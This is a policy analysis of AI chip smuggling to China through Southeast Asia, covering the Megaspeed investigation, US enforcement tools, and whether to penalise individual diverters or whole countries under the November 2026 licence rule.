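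After the new rule, customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 at Kuala Lumpur International Airport on 15 October, according to Outlook India. The 30 servers were declared as electronic components and were meant for re-export to another Asian country, which officials did not name. They were worth about $12.1 million, or roughly $400,000 each, a price consistent with advanced AI equipment. Officials blamed a suspected syndicate for five attempted operations, including the one in June.

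These seizures are good evidence that Malaysia can catch some smugglers, and that it had started to do so before the United States imposed its licence requirement on the country in November. But they are small compared with the alleged trade. At the same price per server, the 102 seized in 2026 would be worth about $41 million. The Super Micro defendants allegedly sent servers worth more than twelve times that to China in about three weeks. The syndicate's earlier shipments may also have got through, since officials have not said what happened to the other attempts.

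### Megaspeed

Investigators in three countries are examining Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), it was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. That November, a newly created company called Swiftdata became its sole owner. The same month, the United States extended its licence requirement to buyers with Chinese parent companies, which made Megaspeed's ultimate ownership important. The company records Liang described do not show whether the change of owner was connected to the new rule.

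Megaspeed quickly grew into what Bloomberg called the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Malaysiakini put its reported purchases between June 2024 and February 2026 at $4.8 billion, with the chips allegedly going to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia to serve Chinese customers. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology in the year to June 2025, according to trade records cited by the New York Times and repeated in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). None of these purchases by itself amounts to diversion. Speedmatrix imports its own servers and installs them in Malaysian data centres where it is a tenant, and at the time an American seller needed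 no licence to supply such a buyer unless the buyer had a Chinese parent.

Singapore's police and customs began to investigate several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. The companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. On 24 June 2025, American officials from BIS carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, with its former chief executive Alice Huang present. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it first learned of American interest in the company from this check, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

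Singapore police concluded in February 2026 that there was too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from coming back to Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Investigations into cross-border trade often lose access to suspects in this way. Critics could reasonably ask why Singapore let Huang leave while the American inquiry was open. The police say they had no offence to charge her with, and it would also be a problem if governments held people without one.

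Megaspeed denies any illegal trade. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it in the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. But Malaysia's ministry said in November 2026 that its visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared either Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. The US Commerce and Justice Departments said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month as the BIS check, which suggests that Nvidia was not satisfied. The figures that Bloomberg and Malaysiakini reported extend well past that date, so either hardware continued to arrive through other sellers or from earlier orders, or most of the buying took place before Nvidia stopped.

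An inspection that found every server in place would not fully settle the question either. The Super Micro defendants tried to satisfy inspectors with copies, so a full count does not always mean the real servers are there. If Megaspeed kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers, every server would be in place, but whether the sales were lawful would depend on the disputed reading of the 2023 rule. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance with export controls.

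Malaysian ministers gave statements about Megaspeed that were hard to reconcile. On 10 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said that his ministry had not begun an investigation of Speedmatrix because nobody had presented evidence that it had broken Malaysian law. Three days later the ministry said that it was working with customs to find out whether chips imported into Malaysia had been re-exported lawfully. The home minister then disclosed that police had been investigating chip diversion since April 2025, but did not say whether Speedmatrix was a target. These statements could all be true if the police inquiry was general and the ministry took up the company's case only after the publicity. In that case, Malaysia would have known about the general problem for a year and a half before it examined the shipments of the region's largest buyer. BIS put Megaspeed and six related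 firms on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. None of the three governments has announced a finding that Megaspeed's chips went to China.

### The Gulf

Evidence about the Gulf is much weaker. In March 2025, CNA reported that a US Commerce Department inquiry had tracked organised smuggling of AI chips from several places, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The report shows that American officials suspected a route through the Emirates, but it does not identify a company, a shipment or a date. The prosecutions described above involve Southeast Asia, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Dubai's part in the Khan network makes the suspicion easy to believe but is not evidence that chips were smuggled through the Emirates.

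The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia belong to country group D:4, so from November 2023 American sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips there, but not to send them to Malaysia or Singapore. Smugglers therefore had good reason to route chips through Malaysia rather than the Emirates. This could explain why the documented cases come from Southeast Asia, although another reason may be that investigators looked there. Until an indictment or a published investigation names a Gulf intermediary, it would be unfair to equate the Emirates' record with Malaysia's.

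### How many chips reached China

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved to China in total, but court cases can supply a rough minimum. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China in the spring 2025 part of the Super Micro case and more than $300 million worth in Lui's, and they estimate that Hsu got about $50 million worth of chips through. At the price in Lui's order, and assuming the usual eight chips to a server, the combined $860 million or so would have bought around 24,000 H100s. The true number in these cases could be lower, because some of the servers held newer and more expensive chips. If all $2.5 billion of the servers in the Super Micro case went to China, which prosecutors have not said, the same method gives a total of about 80,000.

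The technology publication The Information alleged a much larger figure, according to Outlook India's summary of its investigation. It alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move around 240,000 H100, H200 and A100 chips to China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, and linked Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the network. Reuters could not verify the allegations. A total of 240,000 chips would be nearly five times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary partner country to import over three years.

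The estimate works out at about $31,000 a chip, close to the $35,000 implied by Lui's order, so the number of chips and their value are at least consistent. But one may have been calculated from the other, which would make the agreement mean little. The reported value also exceeds everything Megaspeed is said to have bought, so other companies would have had to supply a good part of the chips even if Megaspeed had diverted all of its own. The Information described two ways of serving Chinese customers, physical shipment and rented capacity in Southeast Asian data centres. If some of the 240,000 chips stayed in those data centres, fewer than that crossed into China. Outlook India's summary gives no range for the estimate, which is best treated as an unconfirmed allegation about one network.

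Trade figures don't show how many chips were diverted either. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in one recent financial year, yet the Singaporean government said that only 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips physically came to the country for use in its data centres, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026). Companies often buy through an office in one country and install the equipment in another, so most of that gap could be legitimate. The court cases suggest that at least tens of thousands of chips were diverted, and the one large press estimate is ten times higher. These estimates are enough to show that diversion is a serious problem, but too far apart to rank partner states by how many diverted chips passed through them.

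### What each government knew, and when

| Country | Route | When the government knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Servers arrived from the United States or Singapore and allegedly went on to China | One official allegedly received an email about 27 servers after a January 2024 order; publicly known from March 2025 | Opened a police investigation in April 2025; required export and transit permits from July 2025; seized 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 in October |
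| Singapore | Local companies bought servers under false end-user claims and sent them to Malaysia; Hsu's first batch went on to Hong Kong | From a tip-off, by February 2025 | Raided 22 sites; charged five people and six companies with fraud or money laundering; investigation of Megaspeed continues |
| Taiwan | Servers passed through Super Micro's facilities on the way to Southeast Asia; 74 others allegedly entered China | Date not established; no later than the American charges of March 2026 | Indicted nine people in August 2026 (eight by one count) |
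| Thailand | Reported location of the buyer in the Super Micro case; alleged transit point in two smaller cases | Not established | No action reported in these cases |
| United Arab Emirates | Suspected smuggling route, with no named company or shipment | Not established | Not established |

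## The case for penalising only the firms and people who divert

Most of the evidence in the chip cases so far concerns named people and companies. Prosecutors have emails, packing lists, bank payments and surveillance footage, but they have far less evidence about governments, apart from one email to an unidentified Malaysian official. Supporters of penalising only those who divert chips argue that a penalty should require proof, and that this evidence supports penalties only against people and companies.

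Supporters also argue that this approach is fairer. A penalty on the whole country would fall on the person who chose to lie to a server maker about the end user, but also on a Malaysian university that ordered servers for its own laboratory and can't control what a trading company in the next town does with the servers it buys.

The practical argument is that American investigators depend on local police for information, as they did in the Khan affair. If Washington penalised governments for diversion on their territory, every seizure a partner announced would add to the case against it, giving it a reason not to look for smugglers. Malaysian customs officers might have hesitated to publicise the 102 servers they seized in 2026. This argument is weaker against a penalty for knowing about diversion and doing nothing, since a government could avoid that penalty by investigating.

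### How each tool works

In a US criminal case, BIS or FBI agents gather evidence and a grand jury decides whether there is enough to indict. Prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the law wilfully. The maximum sentence, according to BIS's *Penalties*, is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil fine without a criminal trial, up to a 2025 maximum of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

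Courts send people to prison for these offences. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of imprisonment in the year to September 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. That is about 41 months per conviction, although the total includes gun-running and drug cases, and some of the 65 were companies. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reported that the Commerce and Justice Departments had counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026, while EconoTimes named 14.

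If a defendant is abroad, the United States can ask the host country to extradite them. It has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but not with China or Taiwan. A local court normally checks that the alleged conduct would be a crime under its own law. A charge of breaking American export rules might fail that test in Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. It might also fail in Malaysia for shipments made before the country's permit requirement began in July 2025. A charge of lying to a supplier would have a better chance, because Singapore prosecutes the same conduct as fraud.

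The host country can instead prosecute under its own law, as Singapore has done in the Aperia case. Local police can then seize property and compel witnesses without waiting for Washington, but they may need evidence from the United States. In November 2026 Singapore complained that it had received only "limited" help despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it sought American help in tracing servers, as the conservative website RedState reported in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Police then returned the passport for lack of evidence.

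BIS can act faster with a temporary denial order, which bars a person or firm from taking part in any transaction under US export rules and bars anyone else from joining them in one. BIS's head of export enforcement can issue the order without hearing from the target, but only to prevent an imminent or ongoing violation. It lasts up to 180 days, and he can usually renew it for another 180, or for up to a year where there is a pattern of violations. After a conviction for certain crimes, the Commerce Secretary can deny export privileges for up to ten years. BIS issued 29 such orders in the 2025 fiscal year.

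The US government can put a firm on the Entity List without a conviction or an imminent violation. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, can add a firm by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, as BIS explained in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). To add a firm, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the firm has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (BIS 2025). Uncooperative behaviour can be enough, and in 2024 BIS listed firms that had been evasive during end-use checks (*Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List*, 2024).

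### The listing of Megaspeed

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List. The six are its parent Swiftdata, its affiliates Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand), and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the rule (Federal Register document 2026-23999) took effect when it opened for public inspection, two days before formal publication. Anyone sending these firms an item covered by US export rules, even a spare part, now needs a licence, and BIS will presume denial.

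BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not find that any of the seven had diverted anything. It listed them without first taking public comment, as the law allows.

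Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, and promised to use all legal avenues to protect its rights. That would be a complete defence to a smuggling charge but only a partial answer to a listing, because a firm can be listed for posing a risk before it has done anything wrong. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* noted that the findings behind the decision were unclear, so Alibaba has little to rebut.

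The financing that CNA described may be one ground for concern. Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, and took some of their assets as security. A person familiar with the deal told CNA that such prepayments are common in the industry. But Speedmatrix reportedly pledged its entire business to Apex, so if it had defaulted, a Chinese-owned company might have gained control of chips that it could not have bought without a licence. BIS has not said that this was its reason.

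Apex's listing complicates the claim that individual-level measures punish proven fault. The Entity List is the easiest of these tools to use against a foreign company, and BIS listed Apex because of risk, the same reason it gave earlier that month for requiring licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Supporters of individual-level measures can still defend the listing as the narrower precaution, because BIS needed specific facts about Apex to list it but needed none about a particular Malaysian buyer to require a licence for that buyer's chips.

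### Does one shipment pay?

Penalties on individuals deter smuggling only if a smuggler's expected loss exceeds the expected profit. A realistic example is the order for 27 servers that Greg Lui allegedly diverted in 2024, which cost about $7.6 million. If a smuggler could resell the servers in China for 30 per cent more than he paid, after expenses, he would receive $9.9 million and make $2.3 million. If he were caught and the authorities collected every financial penalty in full, he would lose about $26 million: a civil fine of twice the purchase price ($15.2 million), one criminal fine of $1 million, and forfeiture of the $9.9 million. Leaving prison aside, the shipment would stop being worthwhile once his chance of being caught exceeded about 9 per cent ($2.3 million divided by $26 million).

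Nobody knows the real chance that a smuggler is caught, but the share of smuggled chips that appear in American prosecutions is a rough proxy. An April 2026 study by Epoch, an AI research nonprofit, estimated that 290,000 to 1.6 million advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The prosecutions cover about 24,000 chips at the low end, and about 80,000 if every server in the Super Micro case reached China.

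| Chips in court cases | Chips smuggled (Epoch) | Chance of being caught | Expected financial penalty | Expected profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 1.6 million | 1.5% | $0.4 million | $1.9 million |
| 80,000 | 1.6 million | 5% | $1.3 million | $1.0 million |
| 24,000 | 290,000 | 8% | $2.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 80,000 | 290,000 | 28% | $7.2 million | −$4.9 million |

Smuggling is profitable in three of the four rows. The exception combines the smallest trade Epoch thinks plausible with the assumption that every server in the Super Micro case went to China, which prosecutors have not claimed. The result depends a good deal on the resale margin. The smuggler breaks even at about a 3 per cent chance of being caught if the margin is 10 per cent, and at about 14 per cent if the margin is 50 per cent.

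The sum probably overstates the financial risk. Prosecutors do not convict everyone they charge, and BIS cannot collect $15 million from a shell company that has no money. But investigations take years, so the share of 2024 and 2025 shipments that end up in court may still rise.

The threat of prison can deter some people. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent per shipment and the average sentence is 41 months, each shipment carries about two months of expected prison time, and someone who makes ten shipments has roughly a 40 per cent chance of being caught at least once. That would frighten most executives with a home and a career in California, but a broker who never leaves China can probably ignore it.

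BIS's own head of export enforcement, David Peters, told a House subcommittee that the penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters 2026). He contrasted the limit of about $374,000 with roughly $1.2 million per transaction under the law on arms exports. But raising the limit to $1.2 million would make no difference to a shipment like Lui's, for which the fine can already reach $15.2 million, twice the shipment's value. Improving the chances of catching smugglers and collecting what they owe would do more than raising the limit.

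BIS collects its large fines mostly from companies that are easy to find. It imposed $108 million in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, of which $95 million came from one American software company, Cadence Design Systems, for sales to listed Chinese organisations. Such penalties give American manufacturers a strong reason to check their customers, but they have little effect on a reseller in Southeast Asia that exists only on paper.

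### Suspects abroad and successor companies

Several of the people investigators most want are out of reach, including the Super Micro defendant Ruei-Tsang Chang and the six other people in Singapore's Megaspeed investigation. Reuters could not establish where Alice Huang is. The American sanctions on A. Q. Khan's associates had a similar weakness, because freezing American property has little effect on someone who owns none.

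Companies are easier to block but also easier to replace. After the United States listed the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019, Sugon's leaders formed a new firm, Nettrix, with its technology and customers, according to TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025. The same article reported that Inspur Electronic Information, whose parent BIS had listed in 2023, moved its registered address to a location about two kilometres from its parent's.

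In September 2025 BIS tried to close part of this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended a listing to any company at least half owned by listed firms. It then paused the rule until 9 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Such a rule would help with subsidiaries like Speedmatrix, but it would not have caught Nettrix if its owners were Sugon's former executives rather than Sugon itself.

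Megaspeed may have benefited from the same weakness before any government listed it. Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards. He asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, and the Commerce Department has not answered. BIS has now listed both, but a trade expert told The Atlantic that Megaspeed might still be able to get many types of AI chip, as reported in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). This may be because an ordinary listing covers only items subject to US export rules, which apply to chips made and shipped outside the United States only in certain circumstances.

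### Seventeen months from inspection to listing

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company that June. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026, at least 22 months after the investigation began and 17 months after the inspection. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that Megaspeed had by then bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, more than twice Bloomberg's earlier count.

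Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason is hard to apply to Megaspeed, which knew it was under suspicion once American officials had inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said publicly that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted the company listed for months, but that the Commerce Department "has the pen". Treasury, State and Defense can supply three of the five votes on the listing committee. If Bessent was right, the obstacle was probably not a lack of votes, and the committee may never have voted at all.

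Former officials told CBS News that the problem went well beyond Megaspeed. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, its first such gap since 2008, partly because of Washington's relations with Beijing. Four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm said that dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips had stalled and that frustrated agents had begun passing leads to the FBI. One source put the number of stalled investigations at 50 or 60. A spokesman for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called the allegations of interference "completely false". All the sources were anonymous, though their account of the Entity List matches the public record.

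BIS also has few people for the work. It employs fewer than 200 special agents, according to RedState's summary of The Atlantic's reporting, and three or four at a time had been working as Lutnick's bodyguards. The Commerce Department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him. BIS has 25 export control officers abroad, who carried out most of its 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 fiscal year, averaging about 65 each. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, not only chips, in 73 countries.

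The administration has asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, which would pay for about 290 more agents, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The request would also increase the number of officers abroad to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that investigators had more leads than they could handle. The $179 million increase is small next to the $510 million worth of servers in the spring 2025 part of the Super Micro case alone.

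### Raising the odds of being caught

Supporters of individual-level measures can treat these failures as reasons to enforce the law better. In the middle rows of the table, the smuggler's chance of being caught is between 5 and 8 per cent. Doubling that chance would make the shipment lose money on average, even without counting the risk of prison. Governments could do this without putting an inspector in every data centre, because smuggling on this scale involves many people, any of whom might report it.

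Guilty pleas are one way to get defendants to talk. Ting-Wei Sun, who must now testify in the Super Micro case if prosecutors ask, may be able to say who at the buyer knew about the diversion and whether any official did. Such a plea could therefore produce the evidence needed for a fair case against a government.

American agencies can also pay informants, and a Senate bill introduced in April 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would let BIS pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their tips. For the maximum civil fine on Lui's order, the reward would be $1.5 million to $4.6 million, about as much as the smuggler in the example made from the whole shipment. That would give a warehouse worker who carried boxes of dummy servers a strong reason to report the smuggling. Singapore's fraud case began with an anonymous tip, without any reward. BIS could pay a share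 only of what it collects, however, so rewards would work best when a tip leads to a company with money, such as a manufacturer or a large distributor.

Supporters can also cite the delay over Megaspeed as an argument against penalising Singapore or Malaysia. The United States inspected the company, suspected it of diversion and still left it off the Entity List for 17 months. It would be hard to fault Malaysia for failing to stop a buyer that Washington had not blacklisted. A critic could accept this and still want a country licence requirement, which would have let BIS see Megaspeed's orders in advance and refuse them without first proving anything about the company.

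## The case for restricting the country they operate from

A country licence requirement blocks exports while officials deliberate, whereas the Entity List blocks them only after officials act. While BIS was deciding whether to list Megaspeed, the company's Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix could keep buying servers from any willing seller. If Malaysia had been under a licence requirement, each order would have needed BIS's approval first, and 17 months of indecision would have kept the servers out of the country. This is the simplest argument for restricting a whole country, and it doesn't depend on how the country's government has behaved.

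A more ambitious argument is that restricting the country can change what its government does. Penalties on firms reach only the firms that investigators have already found. Finding the others takes inspections and prosecutions on the partner state's territory, which only its own government can carry out. That government will make the effort only if inaction has consequences for it, so the state that sets the controls should impose them on the country.

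### Objections and replies

Even on Epoch's lowest estimate of the smuggling, American prosecutions cover less than a third of it, so penalties on firms seem to miss most of the trade. Penalties probably also deter some brokers who haven't been caught, such as one in Penang who reads about a guilty plea in Texas. But at the odds of capture that Epoch's estimate implies, an order like Greg Lui's would usually still have been profitable, and the people behind a blacklisted company can start another, as Sugon's leaders did.

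The objection that licences have the same weakness is harder to answer. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly lied to a manufacturer that knew the product and later sent auditors. It could have told BIS the same story, and a licensing officer would have had only the paperwork to go on. The officer could have seen every supplier's sales to that buyer, but BIS already has more leads than it can handle and might not have added them up.

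The claim that only the host government can compel people on its territory holds up well, though others can also inspect and prosecute. American officers inspected Megaspeed in Singapore, manufacturers audit their customers, and American courts can try anyone who travels to the United States or is extradited there. But a visiting inspector mostly sees what the company chooses to show, which in the Super Micro case was allegedly a warehouse of dummies. Local police can search a building against its owner's wishes, seize bank records and hold a suspect's passport.

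The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that a government will use those powers only under threat. Governments do have reasons to hold back, since policing costs money and slows trade through their ports, while much of the harm from a diverted chip falls on the United States and its allies. But Singapore's raids and Malaysia's export permit and server seizures all came before the November licence requirement.

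Supporters can reply that these governments were already under pressure. Singapore's raids came six weeks after BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, with its caps on chip imports. When Malaysia introduced its permit, BIS had dropped that rule but promised a replacement. The timing doesn't establish whether the threat of restrictions prompted either government to act. But the case for restrictions doesn't require that governments act only under such a threat, as long as the threat makes them act more often or sooner.

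Even this weaker claim requires a penalty that the government can end by acting. American laws have penalised whole countries before, but the sanctions on Pakistan in the 1990s gave its government no way to end them. Chip restrictions on Malaysia could have the same defect if they stayed in place whatever Malaysia did.

Restricting a whole country also mostly burdens people who do not set its policy. If a Malaysian university waits months for its servers, no customs official loses anything. Supporters would say the pressure works because the university and the data-centre companies will complain to their ministers. That may be realistic, but using honest buyers to press their government needs a better justification than that some of their compatriots smuggle. Washington can at least give governments less reason to hide diversion by counting seizures and prosecutions in a country's favour,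 which the new rule seems to allow.

### Who supports it

The main backers in the administration appear to be the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which described it as "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies. This is odd wording for an agency announcing its own regulation, and *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, interprets it as a sign that the government had been split over whether to issue the rule at all. That fits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that Commerce had held up the listing of Megaspeed. BIS will still decide the licences, so the new requirement depends on the agency whose slowness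 supporters of state-level measures complain about.

Congress has shown more interest in rented computing power. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill, which has not become law, would give BIS clearer authority over renting. Voting for it does not imply support for penalizing partner governments. The bills that would have tied aid for Pakistan to its cooperation over Khan came closer to that.

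Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy institute, called the rule "a major step in the right direction, and a long overdue one". In an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, he said that it targeted countries where the government knew that transshipment or large-scale renting was happening. He gave Thailand as an example, saying that, according to the White House, servers there with Nvidia's GB300 chips had trained Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

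Fedasiuk also pointed to Singapore's large share of Nvidia's revenue, although no major AI developer is headquartered there. This is weaker evidence because, by Singapore's account, few of those chips went to Singapore. His case rests on where chips go and who uses them, and he did not accuse any partner government of allowing diversion. He added that everything would "come down to enforcement".

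### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, while the agency accepts comments until 19 January 2027. Shipments already on their way could go ahead under the old rules if completed within 30 days.

Anyone sending advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs an American licence, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The same rule applies to transfers within any of those countries. A Malaysian company that lawfully bought such servers in 2025 would therefore need American permission to sell them to another buyer in Malaysia.

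BIS decides licence applications case by case. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), officials consider the effect on American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and its coordination with BIS on enforcement. A buyer can do little about its country's export controls or its government's dealings with BIS. A careful firm in Jakarta might wait longer for a licence, or fail to get one, because of how Indonesian officials answer BIS's letters.

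BIS treats some other countries more generously. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS will presume approval for destinations in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia, and for the United Arab Emirates, which has had its own favourable rule since July 2026. A Malaysian buyer thus starts from a weaker position than a Saudi one, although Malaysia needed no licence until November.

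The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Instead, BIS learns of the sale only afterward, from the supplier's monthly report, due on the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its computing power, the quantity and the date.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule describes this power but gives no conditions for removing a country from the list. This is a serious omission if supporters want the requirement to work as an incentive. A government might reasonably hope that better enforcement would win its companies more licences, but it has no stated way to get off the list.

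Being on the list also affects companies that design chips. Contract factories must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres, and so need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The rule removed two ways of rebutting this presumption for designers from some countries, including the five. A Singaporean start-up designing an advanced chip for another purpose may now have more trouble getting it made, although the smuggling cases did not involve chip design.

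The rule's limit of 12 million TPP on renting computing power to Chinese companies applies to data centres in any foreign country. That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy in a year without a licence, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres that already rent that much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted computing used only for recommending products or content. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale therefore considered it unclear whether BIS could make the whole change without a new law. The five-country requirement has a clearer legal basis, because it concerns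 shipments of goods, which BIS has always licensed.

### Two data centres in Johor

Suppose two companies run data centres on the same road in Johor, in southern Malaysia. One is Malaysian-owned, has no Chinese shareholders or customers, and rents computing power to local banks. The other is the subsidiary of an American company. Each orders 100 servers with eight H100 chips apiece, which would cost about $28 million at the price in Lui's order. The 800 chips in each order have a combined TPP of 12.7 million.

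The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. BIS may approve the order, but besides the company itself, it will consider Malaysia's export controls and the Malaysian government's record of working with BIS. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, 800 chips in constant use would bring in about $1.2 million a month. A three-month wait would cost the company about $3.5 million in sales, and some of the banks might go to its neighbour.

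The American-owned company's supplier can ship the servers straight away and report the sale the following month. The company's exemption covers only the five-country requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) cautioned that it "does not displace other export controls". If the company planned to rent all 800 chips to a Chinese developer, the deal would exceed 12 million TPP and the supplier would need a licence, because BIS made no exception for data centres run by American firms. If the company decided to rent them out a year later, it would need the licence itself.

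But the American-owned company could rent 400 of the chips to the same developer. That would be 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit, and would not exceed half of the data centre's computing power, the threshold BIS gives for applying its 2023 rule. The company would need no licence unless some other control applied, such as an Entity List restriction on the customer. The Malaysian company, which has no Chinese customers, would still need one.

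The best defence of this difference is that American officials can punish an American parent company. It has executives, bank accounts and a reputation in the United States, and BIS can fine it after a violation, as it fined Cadence. A Malaysian company with no American assets has less to lose, so there is more reason to check it beforehand. That reasoning is sensible, but American ownership is a crude guide to which companies BIS can punish. Janford Realtor, an alleged front for smugglers, was a Florida company. A smuggler could give a Malaysian subsidiary a similar parent, although the monthly reports would give BIS the parent's name.

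The advantage may also not last. President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought it was unclear what policy would follow.

### Risk and fault

BIS imposed the five-country licence requirement because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. An insurer charges more for a house on a flood plain without accusing the owner of anything. Likewise, a risk-based measure can be justified even if a country's government is honest and hard-working, provided that chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with a forbidden buyer.

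A fault-based measure responds to what a government did or failed to do, so it requires evidence about officials as well as chips, and the government should have a chance to answer. The same fact can support a risk-based measure and weaken the case for a fault-based one. Malaysia's seizures of servers, for example, confirm that smugglers were using the country, but they also show that Malaysian customs officers stopped the shipments.

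The risk argument would be stronger if BIS had given its reasons. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small outlet Bureaucracy Times, objected that the rule contains no country-by-country account of the evidence. The court cases give some support for including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The reason for including Brazil is less clear, and even Fedasiuk called it "the outlier". He guessed that BIS was worried because Brazil is a hub of computing power with looser rules on disclosing who runs a company. He may be right, but without stated reasons, the Brazilian government would also have to guess what to change to reduce the risk.

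BIS can weigh a government's cooperation in licence decisions without punishing it for past failures. If Malaysian officials answer BIS's requests quickly and inspect suspicious exporters, a server sold to a Malaysian company is less likely to reach China, whoever is to blame for earlier failures. Refusing a low-risk buyer in order to teach its government a lesson would be punitive.

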